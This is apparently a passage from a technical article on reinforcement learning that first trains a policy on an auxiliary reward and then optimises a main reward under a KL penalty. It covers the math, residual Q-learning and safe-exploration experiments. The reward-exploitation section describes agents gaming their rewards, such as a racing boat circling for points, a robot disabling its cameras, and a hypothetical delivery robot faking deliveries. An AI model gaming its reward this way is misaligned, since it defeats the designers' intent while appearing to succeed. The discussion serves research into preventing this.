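# Training on an auxiliary reward first, then optimising the main reward under a soft penalty for leaving the first policy

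## What does it mean to train on one reward and then stay close to that policy?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a numerical score after each action and adjusts its behaviour to raise its total score. Engineers usually want the program to meet several goals at once. A robot, for example, should finish its job, avoid collisions, save battery and move smoothly. One approach is to train in two stages. The program first learns from a secondary objective alone, such as safety. It then learns its main job, and loses some score whenever its behaviour departs from what it learned in the first stage.

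### A robot that learns care before speed

At each moment, a delivery robot in an office building is in some state (its position, speed and sensor readings) and picks an action, such as braking or turning. It picks according to a policy, written π, which gives each action a probability in every state. At a blind corner, a careful policy might brake with probability 0.9 and keep its speed with probability 0.1.

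The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Training maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones counting a little less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A value function gives the average return from a given state under a given policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) illustrates the difference between reward and return with a drone that provides wireless coverage. Hovering over a crowd of users earns the most immediate reward, but if the battery is low, flying off to recharge may bring a higher return.

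The delivery robot has two rewards. Its auxiliary reward, the secondary objective, deducts points for collisions and near misses and adds a little for ground covered. Its main reward pays for parcels delivered, and pays more for fast deliveries. In stage one the engineers use the auxiliary reward alone:

π₁ = the policy that maximises E[ Σₜ γᵗ · r_aux(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here E is the average over many runs, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at time t. The engineers then freeze the result, the first policy π₁, so that further training cannot alter it. In stage two they look for a new policy π that maximises

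E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ( r_main(sₜ, aₜ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₁) ) ]

with the KL term computed afresh in each state sₜ. The subtracted term is the divergence penalty, and the penalty weight β sets its price in units of main reward. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far two distributions differ:

KL(π ‖ π₁) = Σₐ π(a|s) · log( π(a|s) / π₁(a|s) )

This divergence is the average log-ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the reference's, taken over actions drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the policies agree. Lambert explains in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models with human feedback, that the penalty is large where the new policy puts substantial probability on something the reference rarely did. The penalty is smaller when the new policy merely stops doing something the reference did. If a robot's reference policy brakes nine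 times in ten, a new policy that always brakes has a divergence of only 0.11, while one that never brakes has a divergence of 2.30.

KL divergence, in this form, compares the policies' action choices in each state and does not directly compare where the robot ends up. Researchers use occupancy for that, which is the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over whole episodes. Two policies with similar action probabilities can have very different occupancies, because a small change at one junction can send the robot to a different floor for the rest of the day.

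### What "soft" permits

Suppose that β is 1, and that keeping speed at the blind corner saves time worth 1 point of main reward on an ordinary delivery and 5 points on an urgent one. Ignoring everything that happens after the corner, three candidate policies score like this:

| Probability of keeping speed | KL divergence from π₁ | Net score, ordinary delivery | Net score, urgent delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
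| 0.1 (unchanged) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | −0.01 | 1.99 |
| 1.0 | 2.30 | −1.30 | 2.70 |

On the ordinary delivery, neither departure in the table gains enough main reward to outweigh its penalty, though a slight one, to a probability of about 0.23, would. On the urgent delivery, never braking is the best of the three options. The true optimum is a blend, for which a closed formula exists. The penalty is "soft" because the robot can depart from π₁ whenever the gain in main reward exceeds the penalty, which is scaled by β. The one exception is an action to which π₁ gives a probability of exactly zero, since its log-ratio is infinite and no reward can outweigh the resulting penalty.

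*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a hard constraint. In this standard formulation, the program maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total cost below a threshold d. If each collision counts as a cost, no number of urgent parcels can justify going over the threshold. Even this constraint leaves room for a few unsafe actions, because it applies to whole episodes on average.

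The soft penalty gives an even weaker guarantee. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021), a robotics paper, says that it offers only limited safety guarantees during training. They are limited because the penalty measures how closely the new policy resembles a careful one and doesn't count collisions. The delivery robot could match its careful predecessor almost everywhere and differ only at the top of the stairs, where a different action could make it fall.

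A soft penalty and a hard limit can also be combined, as in an experiment by Yang and colleagues that comes very close to the two-stage pattern. They first used reinforcement learning to train a "guide" on an auxiliary reward for distance moved, under a limit on safety costs. They then froze the guide and trained a "student" on the task reward, with a KL penalty for diverging from the guide and still under a cost limit.

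A simpler alternative is to add the two rewards and train once. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, write the sum as (1 − w) · task reward + w · auxiliary reward, with a weight w between 0 and 1. Under a sum, every collision lowers the delivery robot's reward throughout training. In stage two of the two-stage recipe, a collision carries no penalty of its own, and the robot is penalised only for behaving unlike π₁. Whether this works better than the sum is an empirical question.

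The last alternative is a warm start, which continues training a copy of the first policy on the main reward with no penalty (β = 0). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a mathematical treatment of language-model training, points out that the objective then depends only on expected reward and not on the starting model, which can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities.

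Yang and colleagues tested a warm start in simulated navigation tasks. They pretrained two standard safe-learning algorithms on the auxiliary reward, then trained them on the task without a penalty for leaving the pretrained policy. The warm start did not improve safety and may have done harm, whereas the guide-and-student method behaved safely throughout training. The penalty does not explain all of that difference, because the guide also takes control after the student's first unsafe step in an episode. When Yang and colleagues let the student act alone, it broke the cost limit early in training. Changing how they set the strength of the KL penalty affected how fast the student learned but had little effect on safety.

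Training from a warm start does not always move the policy far from where it began. In a 2026 lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert describes a finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal on models that learn from their own samples. Among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find those closest in KL divergence to the starting model. The penalty therefore strengthens a tendency that may already exist. The starting models in that work were not trained on an auxiliary reward, so we can only guess how far the finding applies to the delivery robot.

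### Where the parts come from

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, trace the stage-two objective from KL control, a branch of the mathematics of steering noisy systems that Emanuel Todorov developed in the 2000s, into reinforcement learning. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reference policy in such an objective as a "constraint, regularizer, or shaping reward". They distilled theirs from what policies for many related tasks had in common, and they penalised their task policies for diverging from it.

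In the special case where the reference policy picks every action with equal probability, the penalty becomes a bonus for randomness. The result is a maximum-entropy policy, which maximises reward plus this bonus. A temperature α sets the size of the bonus.

The first stage builds on earlier work on pretraining without a task. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveys intrinsic rewards, which encourage a program to gather varied experience or develop useful skills before it has a task. Some of these rewards encourage curiosity, for instance by rewarding the program for reaching states that its own model predicted badly. Others encourage it to develop distinguishable skills or to cover as much of the environment as possible. Training on the later task may then use the resulting policy, a set of skills or only the recorded data.

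A more recent related method, *SLAC* (2025), first trains a robot in simulation on an exploration reward plus a safety reward that penalises large or abrupt actions, collisions and excessive force. This stage produces a learned set of commands through which the robot later acts, so the design relies on the choice of commands for safety rather than on a divergence penalty.

The stage-two objective is best known for its use in language models, where Ziegler and colleagues adopted it in 2019. The policy is the language model, its actions are the words it produces, and the main reward often comes from a second model trained on human preferences. According to Lambert, most such systems still use the KL penalty as of 2026, although the lecture reports that several recent recipes for tool-using agents have dropped it.

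These systems resemble the two-stage pattern but are usually not instances of it. The reference is most often an instruction-tuned model, which developers trained to reproduce example answers, not to maximise an auxiliary reward. Lambert mentions that an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint can also serve as the reference, and if that checkpoint had learned from a separate reward, the system would match the pattern exactly.

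### Two ways to exploit a reward

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want. The reward they give the program is a proxy reward, and the outcome they care about is the true reward. Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward while the true reward falls. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, sorts them by whether the fault lies in the reward or in the training environment, such as a bug in a simulator. For the two-stage recipe, it is more useful to sort them by which part of the reward the program exploits.

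A policy may collect the auxiliary rewards and neglect the task. Freitag and colleagues describe a robot that saves energy by standing still. Dharna and colleagues describe a program trained on the score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which includes points for hitting targets along the course. The boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, on fire and crashing into other boats, for a score about 20 percent above that of human players. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of pursuing the game's goal. The designers of both games meant those points to reward progress. Both cases involved training on the game score, with no safe first policy to stay near.

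The boat scored more by circling than by finishing the course, so it needs a different reward. Freitag and colleagues describe the robot's standing still as a local optimum. The full reward may well favour doing the task, but training settles on the points that are easy to get and never reaches the better behaviour. For the robot, a better order of training may be enough.

The two-stage recipe removes the auxiliary terms from stage two, so the program cannot collect them there, but the same problem can reappear in stage one. A delivery robot that loses points for collisions and gains none for moving can earn a perfect score by staying parked. If π₁ then stays parked with probability 0.999, setting off incurs a penalty of about 6.9β at every such step, which discourages the robot from delivering anything. Yang and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem. A guide trained only to act randomly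 within the safety limit was safe but explored little. It explored more widely when they also rewarded it for the distance it moved.

The program may instead exploit errors in the main reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a classic illustration, a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so shuts off its cameras. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study a subtler case in a traffic simulator, where a few automated cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The designers want short commutes but reward average speed, which is correlated with short commutes under ordinary human driving. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the automated cars on average speed with no penalty, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under the base policy. That base policy was a standard model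 of human driving and had not been trained on an auxiliary reward.

They build a definition from such cases. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy did. The definition suits a base policy that already does the job tolerably. It fits the delivery robot less well, because a first policy that has never delivered a parcel is very easy to outperform, and its experience gives little evidence of whether the main reward tracks good deliveries.

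The same gap limits what the penalty can prevent. Suppose the main reward counts a parcel as delivered whenever the robot opens its hatch at a door, even the wrong one. Stage one taught the robot about collisions but nothing about hatches, so π₁ might open the hatch at any door with probability 0.5. Opening it at every door then adds a divergence of only 0.69 per door. If β is 1 and a delivery earns 5 points, the robot gains much more reward from cheating than it loses to the penalty.

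## What does the second stage optimise?

The robot that opens its hatch at every door is very close to optimal for its stage-two objective. When β is 1, the reward is 5 per door and the first policy opens the hatch half the time, the best second policy opens it with probability 0.993. This probability comes from a formula that works for any first policy and any main reward. The formula also shows that, under certain conditions, the two-stage method has the same solution as optimising the plain sum of the two rewards.

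### One decision

Take a single decision with nothing after it. Stage two looks for the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σₐ π(a) · r_main(a) − β · Σₐ π(a) · log( π(a) / π₁(a) )

where the probabilities must add up to 1. Raising π(a) slightly changes this total at the rate r_main(a) − β · ( log( π(a) / π₁(a) ) + 1 ). At the optimum the rate must be the same for every action, because otherwise shifting a little probability from one action to another would raise the total. Setting the rates equal and solving for π(a), as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does with a Lagrange multiplier, gives

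π₂(a) = π₁(a) · exp( r_main(a) / β ) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each action's probability under the first policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's main reward, which is why the operation is called exponential tilting.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a shorter proof that also shows what a less than perfect policy loses. The objective, for any policy π, equals

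β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π₂ )

The divergence is positive unless the two policies agree, so π₂ is the only maximiser, and any other policy scores lower by exactly β times its divergence from π₂. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) credits this result to Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) in control theory and to Ziebart (2010) for the maximum-entropy case, and adds that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Reversing the KL or using another divergence would lead to a different formula.

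Now suppose that the first policy is a maximum-entropy policy for the auxiliary reward, with temperature α. The formula above then applies to stage one as well, with a uniform reference, so π₁(a) is proportional to exp( r_aux(a) / α ). Substituting that into π₂ gives

π₂(a) ∝ exp( r_aux(a)/α + r_main(a)/β ) = exp( [ r_main(a) + (β/α) · r_aux(a) ] / β )

A single training run on r_main + (β/α) · r_aux, with an entropy bonus of weight β, has exactly the same solution.

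Suppose the delivery robot can take a back corridor, a main corridor or a crowded lobby. The back corridor is safest and the lobby is fastest. Stage one uses α = 1.

| | Back corridor | Main corridor | Lobby |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auxiliary reward (safety) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Main reward (speed) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| First policy | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Second policy, β = 1 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 |
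| Second policy, β = 2 | 0.452 | 0.274 | 0.274 |

For β = 1, multiplying the first policy's probabilities by exp(0), exp(1) and exp(3) gives 0.665, 0.665 and 1.808. Dividing these by their sum gives the row in the table. One run on the summed rewards (2, 2, 3) gives the same probabilities. The second policy scores 1.14 on the stage-two objective, compared with 0.51 for keeping the first policy unchanged and 0.59 for always taking the lobby.

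Doubling β changes the summed rewards to (4, 3, 3), and the robot's most likely route switches from the lobby to the back corridor. But the robot still takes the back corridor less than half the time, because a higher β increases the weight of the entropy bonus as well as that of the auxiliary reward. The larger entropy bonus makes the robot's choices more random relative to the combined reward.

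The first-stage temperature α matters as much as β. If the engineers had trained the first policy with α = 0.5, it would have taken the back corridor 87% of the time, and β = 1 would have given the auxiliary reward a weight of 2. The second policy would then be (0.576, 0.212, 0.212). So the same β can constrain the second policy more when the first policy is closer to deterministic, even if the auxiliary reward is the same.

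### Many decisions

In a longer task, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of wherever it leads. The tilt therefore uses a Q-function, written Q(s,a), which gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards:

π₂(a|s) = π₁(a|s) · exp( ( Q(s,a) − V(s) ) / β )

V(s) is the value of state s, and both Q and V include future penalties as well as future rewards. *Advantage Matching* (2026) gives this as the unique optimum of the discounted problem.

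It is less obvious that the equivalence with a sum survives here, since π₁ now reflects auxiliary rewards that may arrive much later. It does survive. For a fully trained maximum-entropy first policy with values Q₁ and V₁,

α · log π₁(a|s) = Q₁(s,a) − V₁(s) = r_aux(s,a) + γ · E[ V₁(s′) ] − V₁(s)

where s′ is the next state. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, derive this identity for α = 1 and episodes of fixed length. The first policy's log-probability is its auxiliary reward plus a change in value, all divided by α.

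The changes in value cancel over an episode. The robot gains each state's value when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, so only the starting state's value remains, and no policy can alter that. Researchers call such an addition to the reward potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that it never changes which policy is best. They also proved that, apart from simple rescaling, any other addition can change the best policy in some environment.

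A robot at a junction illustrates the cancellation. One exit leads to an empty corridor, and the other to a kitchen where the robot can't avoid bumps that lose it 2 points of auxiliary reward. With α and γ both at 1, the first policy picks the corridor with probability 0.881 and the kitchen with probability 0.119. Under a plain sum, the robot would lose the 2 points inside the kitchen. Under the divergence penalty, the 2-point difference arises earlier, at the junction, where log π₁ is −0.13 for the corridor and −2.13 for the kitchen. Inside the kitchen only one action is possible, so its log-probability is zero and there is no further penalty. The totals for the two paths therefore differ by 2 points under either method.

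The whole stage-two objective therefore adds up to the main reward, plus β/α times the auxiliary reward, plus an entropy bonus of weight β, minus a constant. This requires the same discount factor and the same physics in both stages. If engineers train π₁ in a simulator and run stage two in a building with slippery floors, the values inside π₁ are based on the simulator's physics and no longer cancel.

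### Residual Q-learning

If log π₁ encodes the auxiliary reward, an algorithm can optimise the sum of both rewards without access to the auxiliary one. *Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) builds a family of algorithms on this idea. They aim to find the maximum-entropy policy for r_main + c · r_aux, where c is a chosen weight, using only π₁ and r_main. To do this, they learn the difference Q_R = Q_total − c · Q₁ instead of Q_total.

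The derivation takes two substitutions. First, write the unknown r_aux(s,a) as Q₁(s,a) minus the discounted value of the next state. The Q₁(s,a) term then cancels against the one that Q_R subtracts. Second, write Q₁ at the next state as α · log π₁ plus V₁. The V₁ terms cancel too, and what remains is the update rule

Q_R(s,a) ← r_main(s,a) + γ · E[ α₂ · log Σₐ′ exp( ( Q_R(s′,a′) + w · log π₁(a′|s′) ) / α₂ ) ]

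with α₂ the new policy's temperature and w = c · α. The auxiliary reward has disappeared. Its temperature α survives only inside w, which engineers tune by hand, so they don't need to know α either.

Li and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. They first used reinforcement learning to train policies on a basic reward for doing the job (the auxiliary reward here), then added a reward for a preference (the main reward). This is the reverse of the delivery robot, where the preference came first and the job second. The second stage used a log π₁ term and an entropy term, which are the two parts of a KL penalty, but weighted them separately instead of subtracting a single penalty.

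| What the added reward asks for | First policy | Residual Q-learning | One run on both rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pole: keep the cart near the centre (average distance) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Driving up a hill: avoid negative actions (number per episode) | 42.3 | 37.9 | 27.9 |
| Highway driving: keep to the rightmost lane (1 = always) | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Parking: don't touch the slot's boundaries (share of episodes) | 57.6% | 96.1% | 74.2% |

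Success on the original tasks barely changed; in parking, it went from 99.1% to 98.7%. In the pole and highway tasks, where the program chooses from a short list of actions, the two-stage result matches the single run almost exactly, as the theory predicts. In the other two tasks, which have continuous actions, the two-stage result is better in one and worse in the other. Li and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to approximation errors in the neural networks, so the parking result does not prove that two-stage training has a better optimum. The single run also scored better on the basic parking reward (−6.8 against −7.6), so the two runs reached different trade-offs.

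They repeated the tests with first policies trained to imitate those learned by reinforcement learning. The second stage raised the parking success rate from 70.9% to 83.6%, probably because the added reward confined the car to the slot it was meant to reach. On the highway, the success rate fell from 96% to 93%.

In one comparison with a simpler design, the program stayed close to π₁ at each policy update but estimated future returns from the main reward alone, ignoring the penalties for later departures. In the parking task, it did much worse than residual Q-learning at both parking and respecting the boundaries. This design amounts to adding two Q-functions, each of which assumes that the robot will later pursue only one of the rewards. Penalising only the current step's departure from π₁ can therefore miss the best compromise between the two rewards.

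Li and colleagues also tried subtracting the KL penalty from the main reward at every step and running soft actor-critic, a standard maximum-entropy algorithm. It failed to learn a policy that could park. They suggest that staying close to the first policy in probability doesn't guarantee success at the basic task. But soft actor-critic also failed when they ran it on the main reward plus a weighted log π₁, which has the same optimum as residual Q-learning, so the objective can't be the whole explanation. They also suggest that log-probabilities inside the reward make the Q-function harder to learn, which is consistent with both failures.

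### Separate weights for the two halves of the KL term

Wang and colleagues carried the idea over to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that turned out well. In their Residual Policy Gradient, the program receives at each step

r_main(s,a) + w · log π₁(a|s) − α₂ · log π(a|s)

The w term rewards actions that the first policy favoured, and the α₂ term is an entropy bonus. An ordinary KL penalty sets both weights to β, so β controls both how strongly those actions are rewarded and how random the new policy is. Separate weights allow the two to be adjusted independently. In the three-route example, the robot takes the back corridor with probability 0.576 when w = 2 and α₂ = 1, compared with 0.452 when β = 2. The auxiliary reward has the same weight in both cases, but the smaller entropy bonus makes the robot's choice less random.

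Their experiments used walking machines simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained the first policies by reinforcement learning on the standard locomotion reward, with an entropy bonus at every step. The second reward added a requirement for each machine. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had to keep one joint near zero, as if its motor were broken. The one-legged Hopper had to reach greater heights, and the four-legged Ant had to move sideways. The table gives the sum of both rewards, averaged over 500 episodes with the best checkpoints from five random seeds.

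| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First policy, unchanged | 5,357 | 5,134 | 4,875 |
| Second stage on the new reward, no pull towards π₁ | −1,314 | 3,715 | 4,341 |
| Second stage with KL penalty | 5,419 | 3,864 | 4,019 |
| Second stage with separate weights | 5,488 | 4,401 | 5,568 |
| One run on both rewards | 5,556 | 5,143 | 6,185 |

By the equivalence, the KL row should match the bottom row. On HalfCheetah it comes close, and training without the pull towards π₁ does far worse. On Hopper, the first policy was already nearly as good as the single run, and every second stage lowered the total. On Ant, the locomotion reward fell from 4,581 after the first stage to 369 with the KL penalty. With separate weights it fell only to 1,341, and the policy earned more of the new reward, but the single run reached 3,543 on locomotion. The Ant scores vary by roughly 600 to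 1,500 points around their averages, so it means little that the KL penalty scored slightly below no pull at all.

Wang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to first policies that were neither optimal nor truly maximum-entropy. For example, their policies choose actions from a bell curve with the same width in every state. The penalty for a departure of a given size is therefore the same everywhere, whether the departure would trip the machine or do no harm. The log-probability reflects which action the first policy preferred, but not how much the preference mattered.

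### When the equivalence fails

Stage two always optimises the main reward plus β · log π₁ plus an entropy bonus, but translating log π₁ back into the auxiliary reward can fail. Suppose the engineers stop stage one too early, and the first policy for the three routes is (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) instead of (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The order of preference is still right, but the log-probabilities match auxiliary rewards of about (0.47, 0.34, 0) instead of (2, 1, 0). With β = 1, the robot then takes the lobby 79% of the time, up from 58%.

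A policy can also be poorly trained outside the places it usually visits. The main reward may lead the robot to a loading dock that it rarely visited in stage one, where the probabilities of π₁ are close to arbitrary. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method, which needs the first policy to indicate good behaviour in the states that the new policy visits. They suggest adding back to the second reward any part of the original objective that engineers can write down, such as avoiding collisions.

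Without an entropy bonus, the best policy for the auxiliary reward is (1, 0, 0), which always takes the back corridor. Since the formula multiplies π₁ by a finite factor, the main corridor and the lobby still have probability zero, whatever β and the main reward are. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rules this out by assuming a reference policy that gives every action a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

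Adding a little noise to the first policy makes the other routes possible again but does not restore the missing information. With a first policy of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the stage-two penalty discourages the main corridor and the lobby equally, although the main corridor earns one point more of auxiliary reward. At β = 1 the second policy is (0.811, 0.023, 0.166), far from the (0.212, 0.212, 0.576) that the summed rewards would give. A tiny probability can also be nearly as restrictive as zero. If π₁ takes an action once in a million tries, that action's main reward must be almost 14β higher than that of an action π₁ prefers before the robot takes both equally often.

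### Where an advantage could come from

When the equivalence holds, training in two stages has the same exact optimum as training on a weighted sum of the two rewards. Any advantage of using two stages must come from the path that learning takes, from reusing the first policy, or from not needing the auxiliary reward in stage two.

*Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the second stage of training with planning at run time. At each step, the planner starts from the actions the first policy would take, adds random noise to produce many candidate sequences, and predicts their outcomes with a model of the physics. It scores each sequence by r_main + w · log π₁, then averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Because no second policy is trained, the log π₁ term replaces the divergence penalty. In the MuJoCo tests, the first policies were trained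 by reinforcement learning on a basic locomotion reward.

On Ant, this planner scored 6,847 in total reward, compared with 6,334 for the first policy alone and 5,161 for a planner that used the actual basic reward in place of log π₁. The shaping term explains how log π₁ can work better than the reward it stands in for. A planner looks only a short way ahead. When it adds up log-probabilities over that stretch, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving those of the first and last states. The last state's value gives the planner an estimate of the reward beyond its horizon, which it would otherwise miss.

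When Wang and colleagues also gave the first policy's value function to the planner that used the actual reward, its score on Ant rose to 6,437. The same addition helped on Hopper but hurt slightly on HalfCheetah and more on a swimming machine, so this explanation doesn't cover every case. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and the swimming machine, a planner that dropped log π₁ but still sampled around the first policy's actions did as well as the full method, so a good starting point was apparently enough there.

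The new reward alone was not enough in a harder test with GT Sophy 1.0, a racing program trained by reinforcement learning that has beaten the best human players of the game Gran Turismo Sport. Sophy gains time by cutting across the grass, which would be risky with a real car. The new reward was for staying on the track. Sophy alone lapped in 117.8 seconds, with about 93 time steps off course. With the planner, it took 123.3 seconds and went off course for 9 steps, or 122.9 seconds and 4 steps after further training of the physics model. Without the log π₁ term, the car left the track at the first corner and never completed a lap. Residual Q-learning produced a second policy that was off course for less than one step per lap, but it needed 80,000 laps of practice, compared with about 2,000 for the planner's physics model, and drove cautiously, taking 130 seconds per lap.

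Xu and colleagues found a related effect in a setting less like the two-stage recipe. Their first policy learned by imitating an expert, and their second stage had no lasting penalty for leaving it. Starting from that policy alone gave little benefit over starting from scratch. When they also used the policy's log-probability as the initial reward, which later training could change, learning was faster on eight simulated control tasks.

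The Sophy experiment also shows why it is useful not to need the auxiliary reward. Sophy's original reward was complex, and Wang and colleagues had access only to the finished policy. *MEReQ* (2024) goes further by inferring the new reward from the times a human steps in to correct the robot, then applying residual Q-learning. *Q-Adapter* applies the same framework to language models when neither reward is known. For the delivery robot, the benefit may be small because its engineers wrote the safety reward themselves and could add it to the main one.

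Reusing a first policy is useful when it serves many later tasks, or when the desired balance between rewards keeps changing. If the policy makes only a single decision, engineers could even skip stage two. They could train one policy per reward with the same penalty towards a shared reference, raise each policy's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiply them. If the weights add up to 1, the result is the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026) do this in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* for image generators, which turn noise into a picture over many small steps. They start from models each trained on one reward, such as visual appeal or a match with the text prompt, under a KL penalty towards the pretrained generator. At every step they combine the models' predictions using a closed formula, so changing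 the weights requires no further training.

Multiplying policies over many steps normally has the same problem as adding Q-functions, because each policy is chosen as if only its own reward mattered in later steps. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by changing the objective, judging each step by how much it would help if the pretrained generator made all the remaining ones. Their formula is exact for that objective, but optimising it is not the same as finding the best policy for the whole sequence.

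## What happens when the first policy learns safety or exploration before the task is known?

Engineers sometimes have to train a robot before they know its task. A company might train delivery robots in a simulator without knowing which buildings they will serve. At that stage the robots can learn to move around without collisions, but not to find particular doors. Yang and colleagues designed the guide-and-student method, SaGui (short for "safe guide"), for this situation. It follows the two-stage procedure closely but adds a limit on safety costs in both stages and a rule that lets the guide take over the controls.

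### Training the guide

The guide trains in a controlled environment where accidents do no harm. The environment has no goal and gives a cost of 1 for each unsafe interaction. The auxiliary reward at each step is the distance between the current state and the next one, which for a robot on a flat map is how far it moved. Yang and colleagues maximise this reward plus an entropy bonus, while keeping the expected total cost below a limit d.

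The algorithm enforces the limit by subtracting the predicted future cost, multiplied by a safety weight, from the predicted future reward. The safety weight rises while the predicted cost is above the limit d and falls while it is below. Once training has settled, the guide is roughly the maximum-entropy policy for a reward equal to the distance moved minus the safety weight times the cost.

Penalising the student for leaving this guide is equivalent to adding the guide's training reward to the main reward, so the student is rewarded for exploring as well as for avoiding hazards. The reward for exploring can interfere with the task once a delivery robot has reached a door and needs to stop.

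### Training the student

The student has to be a new network, because the guide has no input for the position of the goal. At each step the student receives

r_main + β · log( π₁(a|s) / π(a|s) ) − α · log π(a|s)

where π₁ is the frozen guide, π is the student and the last term is an entropy bonus. Collecting the terms gives

r_main + β · log π₁(a|s) − (α + β) · log π(a|s)

In practice, the algorithm adds β · log π₁ to the task reward and treats the rest of the penalty as an entropy bonus. It adjusts the weight of this bonus to keep the student's entropy above a set minimum. The pull towards the guide and the entropy bonus therefore have separate weights, much as in Residual Policy Gradient.

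The student also trains under a cost limit, so it has its own safety weight, and Yang and colleagues set β equal to that weight. While the student's predicted cost exceeds the limit, β grows and the actions the guide favours become more valuable. As the student becomes safer, β shrinks and the task reward dominates. No one has to schedule these changes, but they depend on accurate cost predictions. If the student's network underestimates the danger of unfamiliar corridors, β shrinks too early.

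The safety weight also multiplies the predicted cost in the student's own objective. When the student is unsafe, the objective therefore penalises both accidents and departures from the guide more heavily.

### Sharing the controls

Neither correction helps much at the start, when the student has barely trained. Yang and colleagues therefore let the guide choose some of the actions, and compared two ways of doing this. Under "linear decay", the guide starts with full control and its share falls steadily. The two policies can alternate within an episode early in training, but later one of them usually acts for the whole episode. Under "control switch", the student starts every episode, and the guide takes over from the first unsafe interaction until the episode ends.

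Learning from another policy's actions can make training diverge, because the data don't reflect what the student would do. To correct for this, the algorithm weights each recorded step by the student's probability of taking that action, divided by the probability under the policy that took it. An action that the guide took with probability 0.6 and the student would take with probability 0.3 gets a weight of 0.5. The algorithm keeps these weights between 0.1 and 2 so that a few steps can't dominate. With the control switch, it also draws three quarters of its training samples from the student's own experience.

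### When the guide's safety carries over

Yang and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe in the controlled environment is also safe in the target task, under three assumptions. The robot must have the same actions available in both. The cost limit in the controlled environment must be no higher than the limit in the target task. The guide's inputs must also include everything that affects future cost, so that if two situations in the target task look identical to the guide, each action has the same expected future cost in both, whatever policy the robot follows afterwards. They show by induction that if a robot spends T steps in the controlled environment and then moves to the target task, its expected cost is the same for every T.

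In their experiments, the guide's inputs leave out only the sensor reading of the goal, so the third assumption is plausible. It could easily fail for a delivery robot. If the guide trained without parcels, its inputs are the same for an empty robot and one carrying 30 kilograms, although the loaded robot takes longer to stop.

The theorem applies only to the guide, not to the student or the divergence penalty. A guide that takes over mid-episode must also stay within the safety limit from wherever the student has left the robot, not just from the usual starting point. Yang and colleagues train for this by applying the limit across all the states in the guide's recorded experience, but the student may still reach states outside it.

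### What kept the robot safe

The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot with distance sensors must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The simplest environment has a fixed goal and one fixed hazard. The next has a car-like robot, four hazards, four vases to avoid and a goal that moves between episodes. In the hardest, the goal, eight hazards and a vase all move between episodes. The cost limits were 5, 8 and 25 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so a "safe" policy could still have several unsafe interactions per episode. Yang and colleagues ran every experiment with 10 random seeds and published the results as learning curves.

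With the control switch, SaGui stayed within the limit throughout training in all three environments. Two standard safe-learning algorithms that started from scratch exceeded the limit early in the two easier environments and never became safe in the hardest. The warm start did not solve the problem, even though its pretraining, unlike the guide's, included the sensor readings of the goal. With linear decay, SaGui also exceeded the limit in the two harder environments.

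The only other method that stayed safe throughout was expert-guided policy optimisation, in which an expert already trained on the target task takes over when the learner acts unsafely. But the policy it learned was unsafe without the expert, whereas SaGui's student could act safely alone. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to the pull towards the guide. The comparison is some evidence for this, but the two methods also differ in their experts and in how they learn.

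Their tests of individual components, all in the simplest environment, give a clearer picture:

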